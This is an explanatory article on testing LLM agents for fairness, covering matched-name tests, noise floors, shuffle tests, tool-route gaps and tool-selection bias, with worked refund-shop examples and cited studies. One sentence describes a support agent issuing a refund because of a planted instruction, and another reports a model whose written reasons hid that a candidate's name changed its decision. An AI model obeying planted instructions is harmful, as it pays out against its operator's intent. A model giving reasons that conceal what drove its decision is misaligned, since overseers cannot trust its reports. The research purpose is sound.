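The team then had two copies of a model discuss a question, with one copy assigned an identity such as "a Black physician". When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded how often each adopted the other's answer. Across 8 million conversations with eight models, a few patterns recurred on all three sets of questions. Models changed their answers less often when assigned a Black, older or female identity than when assigned a White, young or male one, mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families. GLM 4.7 Flash adopted the other speaker's answer more often when it learned that the speaker was Black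 rather than White.

This is good evidence that questionnaire scores are fragile, but weaker evidence that conversations measure fairness better. The conversations all used one prompt format, so the study doesn't show whether another format would change those results too. The models used no tools, and the main experiments don't compare each model's questionnaire score with its behaviour. Morla and colleagues also predicted that agents could look even-handed in text and still act unequally, but they did not find this in the models they tested.

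A shop should still test behaviour directly, since refunds are what its customers care about. It can borrow the idea of measuring who gets their way. A simulated customer could dispute a correct refusal in the same words under names from different groups, and the shop could count how often the agent gives in for each group.

### Writing a fairness claim

"Our refund agent is fair" is too vague to test. Jenkins and colleagues argue that an accountable agent must make explicit which conception of fairness it applies. The shop can do that for its agent in seven steps:

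1. **Fix the deployment.** The claim covers one version of the model, instructions, memory and tools, handling English-language claims of up to $200.
2. **Name the people it protects.** Here they are customers. Merchants who pay for refunds would need a separate claim.
3. **Choose the groups and the signal.** The shop compares two ethnic groups, using names in the order record. It plans separate tests for signals in memory and staff notes.
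4. **Choose the outcomes.** The main one is a full refund within one conversation, and a customer who gives up counts as not refunded. The second is whether the agent demands more than one identity check.
5. **List the permitted differences.** Customers who ask for language or disability support may have extra steps. The shop leaves them out of the comparison of identity checks and tests separately whether they get the support.
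6. **Choose a definition for each outcome.** Valid claims have an answer key, so the shop uses equal opportunity for refunds. For identity checks, it compares customers whose claims carry the same fraud risk under its written rules.
7. **Set the largest acceptable difference before testing.** The shop picks 3 percentage points for refunds and 5 for identity checks. These limits are a judgement about harm, which statistics can't supply.

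The main claim is then: "On valid English-language refund claims of up to $200, this version of the agent pays full refunds within one conversation at rates that differ by at most 3 percentage points between customers with names from the two groups."

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 different valid claims from each group, and the agent pays 912 in one and 897 in the other. The difference is 1.5 points, which is below the limit. But the 95% interval is

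$$1.5 \pm 1.96\times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.912\times0.088}{1000}+\frac{0.897\times0.103}{1000}} \approx 1.5\pm2.6,$$

or from −1.1 to 4.1 points. The true difference could be zero, and it could also be above 3. The shop has neither found unfair treatment nor supported its claim. If the difference stayed at 1.5 points, it would need about 3,000 claims from each group to bring the whole interval below the limit.

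## Testing decisions with matched cases

The shop's fairness test was inconclusive partly because chance differences between the two groups' claims added uncertainty. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent the same claims under different names. A *matched set* consists of copies of one case that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, here the customer's name.

Suppose the shop writes 1,000 valid claims and submits each one twice, once under a name from each group. The agent again pays 912 claims for group 1 and 897 for group 2. It pays 882 of the claims under both names, 30 only under the group 1 name and 15 only under the group 2 name. The difference is still 1.5 percentage points, but now only the 45 claims with different decisions add to the uncertainty. The 95% interval is

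$$1.5 \pm 1.96\times 100\,\frac{\sqrt{45-15^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.5 \pm 1.3,$$

or from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The whole interval is below the shop's limit of 3 points, so 2,000 runs have supported a claim that would otherwise have needed about 6,000. The interval also excludes zero, which means that the agent probably does favour group 1 slightly.

### Building the sets

Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending out invented job applications under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Morla and colleagues adapted the method to language models in AgentFairBench, their benchmark for hiring, lending and medical triage. A tester can follow the same steps:

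1. **Write neutral cases.** The AgentFairBench profiles are 40 to 75 words long and contain no name, pronoun, age or location, and no employer or school that would suggest a group. Software searched them for giveaways and a person reviewed each warning. (One false alarm was a "40-year-old" parking structure.)
2. **Make the copies.** Each profile gets six names, one for each combination of white, Black or Hispanic with male or female. The names come from a pool of 30, five per group, so that no single name decides the result.
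3. **Submit each copy separately.** A model that received all six together could notice the comparison and make its answers agree.
4. **Submit every copy again, unchanged.** This shows how much the decisions vary when the name stays the same. Two runs per copy are the minimum.
5. **Compare the decisions and scores within each set.**

Many of the cases should be ones that could reasonably go either way. If every sensible reviewer would approve an applicant, a small bias is unlikely to change the decision. Borderline cases are therefore the largest category in AgentFairBench, with 20 of the 48 public profiles. But a case that its author considers borderline may not be borderline for the model. Claude Haiku, the benchmark's main test model, approved 93.8% of the borderline loans, so changing the applicant's name was unlikely to change the decision.

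Matched sets take more care to build for an agent than for a single question. The refund shop has to change the name everywhere it appears, including the order record, the email address and the customer's signature. Otherwise, the order could belong to Emily while the message comes from Lakisha, and the agent would have good reason to treat the request as suspicious.

The comparison can also be misleading if a language model plays the customer, because the model may write differently as Lakisha than as Emily. The shop would then wrongly attribute the effect of those differences to its refund agent. Using the same fixed messages for both names prevents this. The shop could also leave the name out of the customer model's prompt and have software insert it into the messages afterwards.

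### Four ways to compare the copies

The *flip rate* is the share of matched cases in which changing the signal changes the decision. If $A_{s,g}$ is the decision on case $s$ under a name from group $g$, the flip rate between groups $g$ and $h$ over $S$ cases is

$$F(g,h)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}[A_{s,g}\neq A_{s,h}].$$

In the shop's test, the flip rate is 45/1,000, or 4.5%. This rate does not show which group the flips favoured, so it would be the same if 23 flips had favoured one group and 22 the other.

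With more than two groups, the tester must choose how to combine the comparisons. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, the study of models that grade customer-service calls, averages the flip rate over all pairs of groups. The tester can instead count every case in which the copies didn't all get the same decision, but this gives a larger number that is easy to misread.

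The *score spread* applies when the agent also gives a score, such as 0 to 100 for a job applicant. For each case, the tester subtracts the lowest score in the set from the highest, then averages over cases:

$$D=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Bigl(\max_g X_{s,g}-\min_g X_{s,g}\Bigr).$$

A spread in scores can reveal unequal treatment that the decisions don't show, because two applicants can both get an interview with scores of 95 and 75. Morla and colleagues call this measure the "mean absolute score difference", a name they took from the contact-centre study, where it meant an average over pairs of groups. The two sets of figures therefore aren't comparable.

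The *difference in information requests* is the highest rate at which the agent asks any group for more evidence, minus the lowest. For the refund agent, it would show whether customers from one group have to send extra photos more often for the same cracked kettle.

The *four-fifths ratio* divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A result below 0.8 is a warning sign under US employment guidelines. The shop's ratio is 89.7/91.2, or 0.98. When an agent approves nearly everyone, the ratio stays above 0.8 even if refusal rates differ greatly. Approval rates of 99% and 95% give a ratio of 0.96, although the agent refuses one group five times as often as the other.

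### How a false finding of bias arose

Some of these differences will appear even if the agent ignores names. When Morla and colleagues submitted identical inputs again, Claude Haiku gave the same score only 34.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 45.1% and Claude Fable 55.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that they ran at temperature zero, repeated its score 97.3% of the time. The difference between scores for identical inputs is the *noise floor*, and a difference between groups means little until the tester has compared it with that floor.

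The first draft of AgentFairBench mistakenly compared the score spread across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and the draft presented this as substantial disparity.

Rolling dice illustrates the error. The gap between the highest and lowest roll averages 1.9 with two dice and 4.1 with six. The gap is larger with six because more dice give more chances of an extreme result, not because the dice are more biased.

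For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected spread over six draws is $2.534\sigma$ and the expected difference between two is $1.128\sigma$. An unbiased model would therefore produce a ratio of about 2.25, which accounts for most of the 2.4 ratio the team found.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose an agent approves a certain application 10% of the time, whatever the name. The six copies all get the same decision only if the agent approves all six or refuses all six. The chance that they don't is

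$$1-0.1^6-0.9^6\approx0.469.$$

The chance that two runs of one copy disagree is

$$2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18.$$

A tester who compared these figures would find 2.6 times as much disagreement between groups as between repeated runs, even though the agent has no bias. The flip rate between two groups avoids this error because its expected value without bias is also 0.18. But a tester who computes several flip rates and reports only the largest makes a milder version of the same error.

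#### The correction

The solution is to compare a spread over six with another spread over six:

1. For each case, use the repeated runs to measure how much the score varies when the input stays the same.
2. Draw six values at random from that variation and take the gap between the highest and lowest.
3. Do this many times and average over the cases. The result is the spread to expect from an unbiased agent.
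4. Divide the observed spread by the expected one. A ratio near 1 means that the groups differ no more than repeated runs do.

Multiplying the two-run difference by 2.25 is quicker, but it assumes normally distributed scores. The test should also estimate variation separately for each case. A model may give a strong applicant the same score every time but give a borderline one different scores, and pooling their variation makes the expected spread too large.

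Morla and colleagues computed the ratio for 40 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. Correcting the faulty comparison reduced the number of combinations with a ratio above 1 from 32 to 10.

Some of those ten are also unreliable. Llama repeated its answers so exactly that its noise floor was sometimes close to zero, and dividing by a number that small makes the ratio unstable. One of its ratios was 17.2, with an interval from 5 to 56.

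The four-fifths ratio needs the same caution when there are many groups. Suppose an unbiased agent approves half of all applicants, and a tester gives it 48 different applicants from each of six groups. The lowest approval rate will typically be only about 0.7 times the highest, purely by chance. Matched copies reduce this variation, because clear cases get the same decision under every name.

### Shuffling the group labels

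A score spread also can't show whether the same group keeps coming last. Take two invented agents that score three applicants, each under a name from three groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent L, applicant 1 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Agent L, applicant 2 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Agent L, applicant 3 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| **Agent L, average** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
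| Agent M, applicant 1 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 3 |
| Agent M, applicant 2 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 3 |
| Agent M, applicant 3 | 42 | 41 | 39 | 3 |
| **Agent M, average** | 58.7 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 3 |

Agent L's results vary more than Agent M's, but no group does better than another overall. With Agent M, group 3 comes last every time, though the differences are small.

The *shuffle test* detects agent M's pattern. If names don't matter, any of an applicant's three scores could just as easily have gone to any of the groups. The tester therefore shuffles the group labels among each applicant's scores and recomputes the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. Three scores can go to three groups in six ways, so three applicants give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. Only six of these produce a gap as large as agent M's, so the *p-value*, the chance of a gap at least this large if names make no difference,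 is 6/216, or 0.028. Agent L's gap is zero, so every arrangement has a gap at least as large and the p-value is 1.

With six groups and 24 cases there are far too many arrangements to list. Morla and colleagues used 10,000 random shuffles for each combination, and computed the p-value as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a gap at least as large}}{1+10{,}000}.$$

The labels must stay within their own set. A strong applicant gets high scores under every name, so mixing those scores with a weak applicant's would make a small effect of the name hard to detect beside the difference in merit.

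The shuffle test must use the gap between group averages, not the score spread. Shuffling labels within a set never changes its highest or lowest score, so every shuffle would give the same spread and the p-value would always be 1.

### Results for four models

The AgentFairBench results cover 7,909 decisions that Haiku, Sonnet, Fable and Llama made in June and August 2026. The models decided under up to five sets of instructions. One told them to decide directly, another to reason first, and a third to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A fourth let them ask for more information. The fifth was a control, as long as the "reason first" instruction but without the request to reason.

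This gave 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions for the main analysis. After a correction for running so many tests, the shuffle test was significant in four of them, all in hiring. In two other combinations, the spread was clearly wider than the noise floor. The table shows all six:

| Combination | Spread compared with noise | Shuffle test, corrected p-value | Lowest four-fifths ratio |
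|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable, hiring, debate | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, hiring, debate | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.88 |
| Llama, hiring, reason first | 1.89 | 0.667 | 0.94 |
| Llama, lending, may ask for more | 2.40 | 1.000 | 0.86 |

The two methods disagree completely. The first four combinations resemble agent M, in that the groups tend to rank in the same order across applicants, but the differences between them are too small to widen the spread. The last two combinations resemble agent L.

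Morla and colleagues describe the agent L pattern as scatter rather than disparity, which is reasonable when comparing groups. But if a spread really exceeds the noise, the names are affecting the scores, and an applicant who loses 20 points because of her name has a complaint under individual fairness even if her group doesn't lose on average. The two Llama results are too weak to support such a complaint because their noise floors are unstable.

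#### A small effect with an unexpected direction

Names coded as white and male received the lowest scores in all four significant combinations. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. For comparison, Sonnet's score for an identical input changed by 2.3 points on average between runs.

The evidence for this direction is modest. The shuffle test shows that the group labels matter, but it doesn't test which group is lowest. Haiku came close to significance twice, with white male names lowest in one result and Black male names lowest in the other, which had the largest gap in the study, 4.5 points. In favour of the finding, the team wrote 12 new hiring profiles after the first 12, and white male names came last in the pooled results for each set. If all six groups were equally likely to come last, the chance of that would be 1 in 36.

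Only one of the 34 combinations had a four-fifths ratio below 0.8. Sonnet, deciding directly, advanced applicants with white male names in 24 of 48 runs (50.0%) and those with Black female names in 31 of 48 (64.6%), a ratio of 0.774. Each set of 48 runs came from 24 profiles run twice. One more approval for the white male names would have raised the ratio to 0.81. The shuffle test on the scores is much better evidence of a difference than this ratio.

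Haiku asked for more information about 8% to 17% of job applicants, depending on the group, but the shuffle test found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.78). In an earlier version the p-value was 0.063, close enough to significance that the team discussed it at length. They later found that their code had kept only the last run of each copy, discarding two thirds of Haiku's data.

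That was an error in the analysis code, and testers can look for other errors by using fake agents. The AgentFairBench software includes one that lowers the score by 25 points whenever the name is a Black female name and another that ignores names entirely. The metrics must detect the planted bias in the first and show exactly zero bias in the second.

#### What the missing effects mean

Finding nothing in lending and triage doesn't show that the models are fair there. With 12 cases and three runs of each copy, the shuffle test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases with three runs each, which would raise the chance of detecting the smaller shift to 97%. These tests are cheap to run, as 1,080 decisions on Haiku cost about $2.20.

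The larger limitation is that the models in the benchmark take no actions. Each decision is one call to a model. The "debate" takes place within a single response, and a model that asks for more information gets none and has to decide anyway. So we can learn little from the results about an agent that looks up records, runs checks and reads what comes back.

The names also signal more than race and sex. Ten volunteers rated them without seeing any profile, and 56% of the ratings for Black names suggested lower social class, compared with none for white names. For Hispanic names, 95% of the ratings suggested that the person was born abroad. An agent that treats the groups differently could therefore be reacting to class or immigration status. A tester can't be sure of the reason, though this doesn't excuse the agent for reacting to names. With only five names per group, the test also can't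 separate the effect of a group from the effect of its particular names.

The triage profiles require a yes-or-no decision on whether to escalate a patient, but the clinician who reviewed them objected that triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't turn them away.

### Gender and urgency in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a larger study, avoids that problem by using the five-level urgency scale of American emergency departments. Young and Matthews took records from a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and made a second copy of each with the opposite gender and a matching name. They submitted the resulting 9,346 pairs to five models. A pair counts as a flip if a model gives its two copies different urgency levels.

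They also tried a "blind" version without the name, age or gender. The two copies of a blind case should then be identical, so any flips between them are noise. Young and Matthews present the blind version as a remedy for bias, but it is also useful as a noise floor:

| Model | Flip rate, identity shown | Flip rate, blind | Direction, identity shown | Direction, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
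| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The "direction" columns show the number of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent for every flip in which the man was. A value of 1 means neither sex was worse off.

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate exceeds 5%, the limit they had set in advance for chance variation. The blind results support this conclusion for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano. The other three models flipped about as often, or more often, when the copies were identical, so their flip rates alone are not evidence that gender affected their decisions. The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, by submitting identical cases twice, and 2 of 499 decisions changed.

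The blind version is an imperfect noise floor, because age matters medically and a model's answers may vary more without it. Resubmitting the complete cases to all five models would have shown how much their answers vary by chance.

DeepSeek's results show why the direction of flips matters. Its flip rate was almost the same with and without the patient's identity. The flips were evenly balanced in the blind version, but with the identity shown, roughly 770 rated the woman as less urgent and 360 rated the man as less urgent. For chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10. Random noise can't easily explain such an imbalance, so DeepSeek appears to be biased against women in this task, though its flip rate alone would not have revealed it. Agent M showed the same pattern in a much smaller sample.

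Comparing overall rates would probably not have revealed it either. The share of patients DeepSeek placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points between women and men, within the 5 points the researchers had defined as acceptable.

#### An accidental second change

The two copies of a case must also go through the same system. Young and Matthews tried to find out whether Gemini was reacting to the name or to the stated gender. Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of decisions, changing only the name 18.5%, and removing both 18.0%. Strangely, changing both together flipped only 11.7%.

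They suggest that a name which matches the gender makes the model's judgement more consistent. A simpler explanation is that they sent these extra copies through a different hosting service from the originals, which may have altered the model's answers. That would also explain why three quite different changes produced nearly the same flip rate. Testers should therefore rerun the original cases alongside any new copies, on the same service and preferably in the same week.

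### Signals other than names

The contact-centre study used real call transcripts to compare the effect of names with that of other signals of identity. When only the worker's name suggested a different ethnicity, the 18 models changed their verdicts in 6.0% of cases on average. When the researchers also added language cues, such as a few Spanish words, the figure was 9.7%. Some of the increase may come from changing more of the text. Another model checked that each edited transcript kept its meaning, but new wording can alter a verdict even when it has nothing to do with ethnicity.

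Models' average flip rates across 13 kinds of change ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Information about a worker's past performance produced the highest flip rates, up to 16.4%. Past performance isn't a protected attribute, but past scores can carry old bias into new ones. More accurate models were not reliably fairer.

### Realistic detail can bring bias back

A matched test can also give the wrong answer because its setting is too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns. The instructions always included one of four warnings against bias. In a simple setting, where the model had little information besides the résumé, interview rates for Black and white candidates were nearly equal.

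The researchers then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Across the study, racial and gender gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

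Passages about diversity in Meta's description might have contributed to the gaps, but removing those passages left the gaps about the same size. The gaps also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

The effects of combining details were hard to predict. With Meta's details, asking the three leading models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the racial gap disappear. It returned when the instructions also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

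Part of the explanation may be that the bare setting was too easy. Gemma 2 27B accepted 95% of candidates there but 80% with the realistic details, and Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. A model that accepts nearly everyone makes few borderline decisions that a name could change. If so, the simple test missed some bias that was already there. Either way, a shop that tests its agent on easy claims with shortened instructions may get a reassuring result that doesn't hold in real use. It should run its matched sets with the full instructions, including any pressure to keep refunds low, and with plenty of borderline claims.

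These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models. The gaps run in the same direction as those in the AgentFairBench hiring results, but DeepSeek's triage decisions disfavored women. Testers therefore shouldn't assume which group will be disadvantaged or use a statistical test that looks for bias in only one direction.

#### Anti-bias instructions and stated reasons

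Adding a sentence such as "do not discriminate" is the simplest remedy, but the studies all show that a company can't rely on it. Karvonen and Marks found that their warnings worked only in the bare setting. The improvements in the contact-centre study were modest. In Young and Matthews' triage test, an instruction to ignore demographics barely changed DeepSeek's imbalance, from 2.15 to 2.12. It also raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Neither model improved, but without a noise floor for the new instruction, it's unclear whether they became more sensitive to gender or just more erratic.

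Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activity. They found the directions in it that correspond to race and gender, and moved them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. It also worked when the résumé had no name and revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni group. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading companies don't have.

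Matched cases can reveal bias that doesn't appear in a model's written reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, the model found that Tamika Williams's government and military experience was transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a manager who read only Baker's rejection would have had no reason to suspect that his name affected it.

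## Tracing unequal treatment through tools and teams of agents

The matched test suggested that the refund agent slightly favours group 1, but it couldn't show why. The agent might judge a claim differently when it sees a different name, or the identity check might fail more often for customers in group 2. The shop would have to change the agent in the first case and the identity check in the second.

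Agents can refund two groups at the same rate and still treat them unequally, for example by running extra identity checks on one group, so the shop has to compare the agents' steps as well as the refund rates.

### Gaps in tools, routes and wording

In DUCX, a study of chest X-ray agents, Xu and colleagues compared the steps of an agent called MedRAX. It answers multiple-choice questions about an X-ray using six kinds of tool, including one that drafts a report and one that marks out regions of the image (segmentation). They ran the agent with five models on two datasets, one with 2,500 questions from 675 clinical cases and the other with 2,000 questions about 400 X-ray studies from the MIMIC collection. They looked for three kinds of gap between the sexes and between age groups split at 60.

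A *tool-exposure gap* is a difference in accuracy among the cases where the agent used a particular tool $A$:

$$\Delta(A)=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid g_1,\ A\text{ used})-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid g_2,\ A\text{ used}).$$

A *tool-transition gap* is a difference in what the agent does next. For each group $g$, the tester measures how often the agent goes from tool $i$ to tool $j$,

$$p^{(g)}_{ij}=\Pr(\text{next tool}=j\mid \text{current tool}=i,\ g),$$

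and subtracts one group's figures from the other's. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Current tool | Next tool | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Verify identity | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Look up order | Pass to a human | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Verify identity | Issue refund | 85% | 68% | +17 |
| Verify identity | Verify identity again | 10% | 28% | −18 |
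| Verify identity | Pass to a human | 5% | 4% | +1 |

If these percentages also hold after a repeated check, the agent pays about 90% of claims in both groups. But after the first check, 28% of customers in group 2 have to verify their identity again, compared with 10% in group 1. The table covers only pairs of steps, so it wouldn't show a longer pattern, such as the agent giving up after three failed checks for one group and five for the other.

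A *reasoning gap* is a difference in the written answer. The tester chooses a feature $f$, such as the number of hedging words, and computes

$$\Delta f=\max_g \mu_g-\min_g \mu_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ is the feature's average for group $g$. Xu and colleagues counted hedging words and demographic terms, and had an LLM judge score the quality of the reasoning.

#### What the X-ray agents did

The largest equalised-odds gap was 20.79 percentage points, between younger and older patients, when the agent ran on Qwen3-VL 8B. Its accuracy differed by only 2.10 points between the same groups. The refund agent could also have similar accuracy for two groups but make different kinds of errors. Suppose half of the claims in each group are valid. In group 1, the agent decides 95% of valid claims and 75% of invalid claims correctly, while in group 2 it decides 75% of valid claims and 95% of invalid claims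 correctly. It is 85% accurate for both groups, but it wrongly refuses valid claims five times as often in group 2.

Among questions where the agent used the segmentation tool, the accuracy gap reached 50 points. On the MIMIC questions, the largest gaps instead involved the tool that displays images. After displaying an image on these questions, agents also went back to the classifier more often when the patient was male.

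Qwen3-VL's answers on the clinical cases also differed between the sexes by an average of 5.3 hedging words, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 14.4. This wide interval suggests a few heavily hedged answers produced much of the gap.

### Why a gap at one step may not start there

Xu and colleagues use tool-exposure gaps to identify which tools are likely to cause unfairness. This inference is weak because the agent decides when to use a tool and may use it for different kinds of cases in each group.

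Suppose the shop adds a tool that checks photos of damage. It correctly assesses 95% of clear photos and 75% of blurry ones, whoever sent them, and half of each group's photos are blurry. The agent uses it only on blurry photos from group 1, but on every photo from group 2. On the photos it checks, the tool is then 75% accurate for group 1 and 85% accurate for group 2. Since the tool treats both groups identically, the gap comes entirely from the agent's choices. Xu and colleagues also report how often the agent used each tool for each group, which would reveal the difference in tool use in this example. But even if those rates were equal, one group's cases could be harder. It would be fairer to compare the tool's accuracy on every case, including those where the agent wouldn't have used it.

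The patients themselves also differed. These were not matched sets, so older patients may simply have had X-rays that were harder to interpret.

Chance is the other problem. Like a score spread, an absolute gap averages more than zero even when the groups don't truly differ. With $n$ independent questions per group and accuracy $p$, the average gap from chance alone is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

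The MIMIC dataset has about 1,000 questions per group, so at 50% accuracy, chance alone would give an average gap of 1.8 points. The published figures appear to be averages over random resamples of the results, which would raise the gap expected from chance to about 2.5 points. The two models with accuracy closest to 50% had age gaps of 2.3 and 2.5 points. Their confidence intervals start above zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the gap can't be negative.

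Chance may also explain many of the equalised-odds gaps. The paper doesn't specify how it applies equalised odds to questions with six options. If it takes the largest gap over the options, chance alone would produce gaps of roughly 8 to 13 points, and many of the reported gaps are between 10 and 13. The 20.79-point gap is well above that range. Qwen3-VL also had a 16.89-point age gap on the MIMIC questions, so the difference may be real for this model.

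The 50-point gap is harder to interpret because the paper's text doesn't give the number of cases used to calculate it. With ten cases per group and 50% accuracy, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Six tools, five models, two datasets and two ways of grouping patients give up to 120 gaps. If they were all based on ten cases per group, about five would reach 50 points by chance.

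### Changing one step and running it again

A more reliable way to find the source of a gap is to change one thing and rerun the agent from that point. Morla and colleagues define the disparity of a component in this way. The tester keeps everything fixed except the group signal that enters the component, runs it again and measures how much the action changes. They did not apply the definition to separate components, but the refund shop could:

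1. Run each matched claim many times under both names, and compare how often the agent takes each step.
2. Find the earliest step where the groups clearly differ. Restore the log up to that point, change only the name, and rerun the step. If a difference remains, the agent is reacting to the name.
3. Restore the log again, insert the same tool result under both names, and let the agent continue. If the refund gap disappears, different tool results were causing it.

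The shop needs a separate noise floor for each step. In *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a clinical agent handled 16 invented patients ten times each, with no change to the input. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Using the average as the floor for both decisions would make the drug decision look biased and could hide a real effect on intensive care.

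Flip rates are also a poor way to detect small effects. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability $p_1$ under one name and $p_2$ under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is

$$F=\tfrac12(f_1+f_2)+(p_1-p_2)^2,\qquad f_i=2p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the noise floors under the two names. If changing the name lowers the chance of an immediate refund from 55% to 45%, the flip rate is 50.5%, only one point above the floor of 49.5%. Ten customers in every hundred lose an immediate refund, but the flip rate barely changes. The shop should therefore compare how often each group gets the refund.

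Bellibatlu's team also fixed the order of the agent's steps so that it couldn't take a different route for each group. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the patient's description, but it also means the test can't find the unequal routes that Xu and colleagues were looking for. Even with a fixed order, the agent's later decisions about two matched patients can rest on different evidence, for example if it orders a blood test for only one of them.

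#### When two steps share the blame

Asking a language model to read the log and name the faulty step doesn't work well. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best judge identified the right step only about 14% of the time. Shah's method instead returns to a step, lets the agent decide again, and measures how often the outcome changes.

Redoing an early decision also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear responsible for the outcome. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. In one example, a support agent issues a refund because of a planted instruction. The fault lies in the agent's decision to pay, one step before it calls the refund tool.

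This rule fails when two steps cause the problem together, like the identity check and fraud filter that were unfair only in combination. For such cases, Shah uses *Shapley values*. The tester adds the steps one at a time in many orders, records how much each addition changes the chance of a bad outcome, and averages the changes for each step. In a simulation where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step.

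Shah tested the method only on simulations with known causes and did not study fairness. The method should also work for matched claims, but it needs many reruns and a test system where repeated payments do no harm.

### Fairness to suppliers

An agent can also be unfair to the companies whose tools it chooses between. Suppose the refund agent can book a return through any of five couriers. If it nearly always picks the same one for no good reason, the other four lose business, and customers may get slower service.

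*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten groups of five tools, with the tools in each group doing the same job, such as forecasting the weather. Each group had 100 requests that any of its five tools could handle. Each of seven models answered every request five times, with the list of tools rotated so that each tool came first once.

If $P_i$ is the share of requests that go to tool $i$, the bias between $K$ tools is

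$$\delta_{\text{tool}}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac1K\right|.$$

The bias is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one courier gets 60% of the bookings and the other four get 10% each, the bias is 0.4. Applying the same formula to places in the list gives the position bias, and the combined score is the average of the two.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
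|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Most of the seven models have combined scores fairly close to 0.4, which indicates strong bias. A model that always chose the same tool would have a tool bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0, for a combined score of only 0.4. A model that always chose the first tool in the list would also score 0.4.

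Five of the models also tended to favour the same tools, so a supplier that loses out with one of these models will probably lose out with the others.

#### What drives the choice

The model usually has little information about the tools it can choose from. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that under MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models, the model receives only a tool's name, description and input format, so it can't compare how well two similar tools work.

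Blankenstein and colleagues call the match between a request and a tool's description the strongest driver of tool choice. However, this match correlated only modestly with how often a model chose a tool, at 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Their regressions on seven tool features, including this match, explained less than 40% of the variation for every model.

Their experiments are better evidence that descriptions matter. Replacing the description of the most popular tool with random text moved about 42% of Gemini's choices on average, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34%. Results varied greatly between groups of tools, and a swap sometimes had almost no effect.

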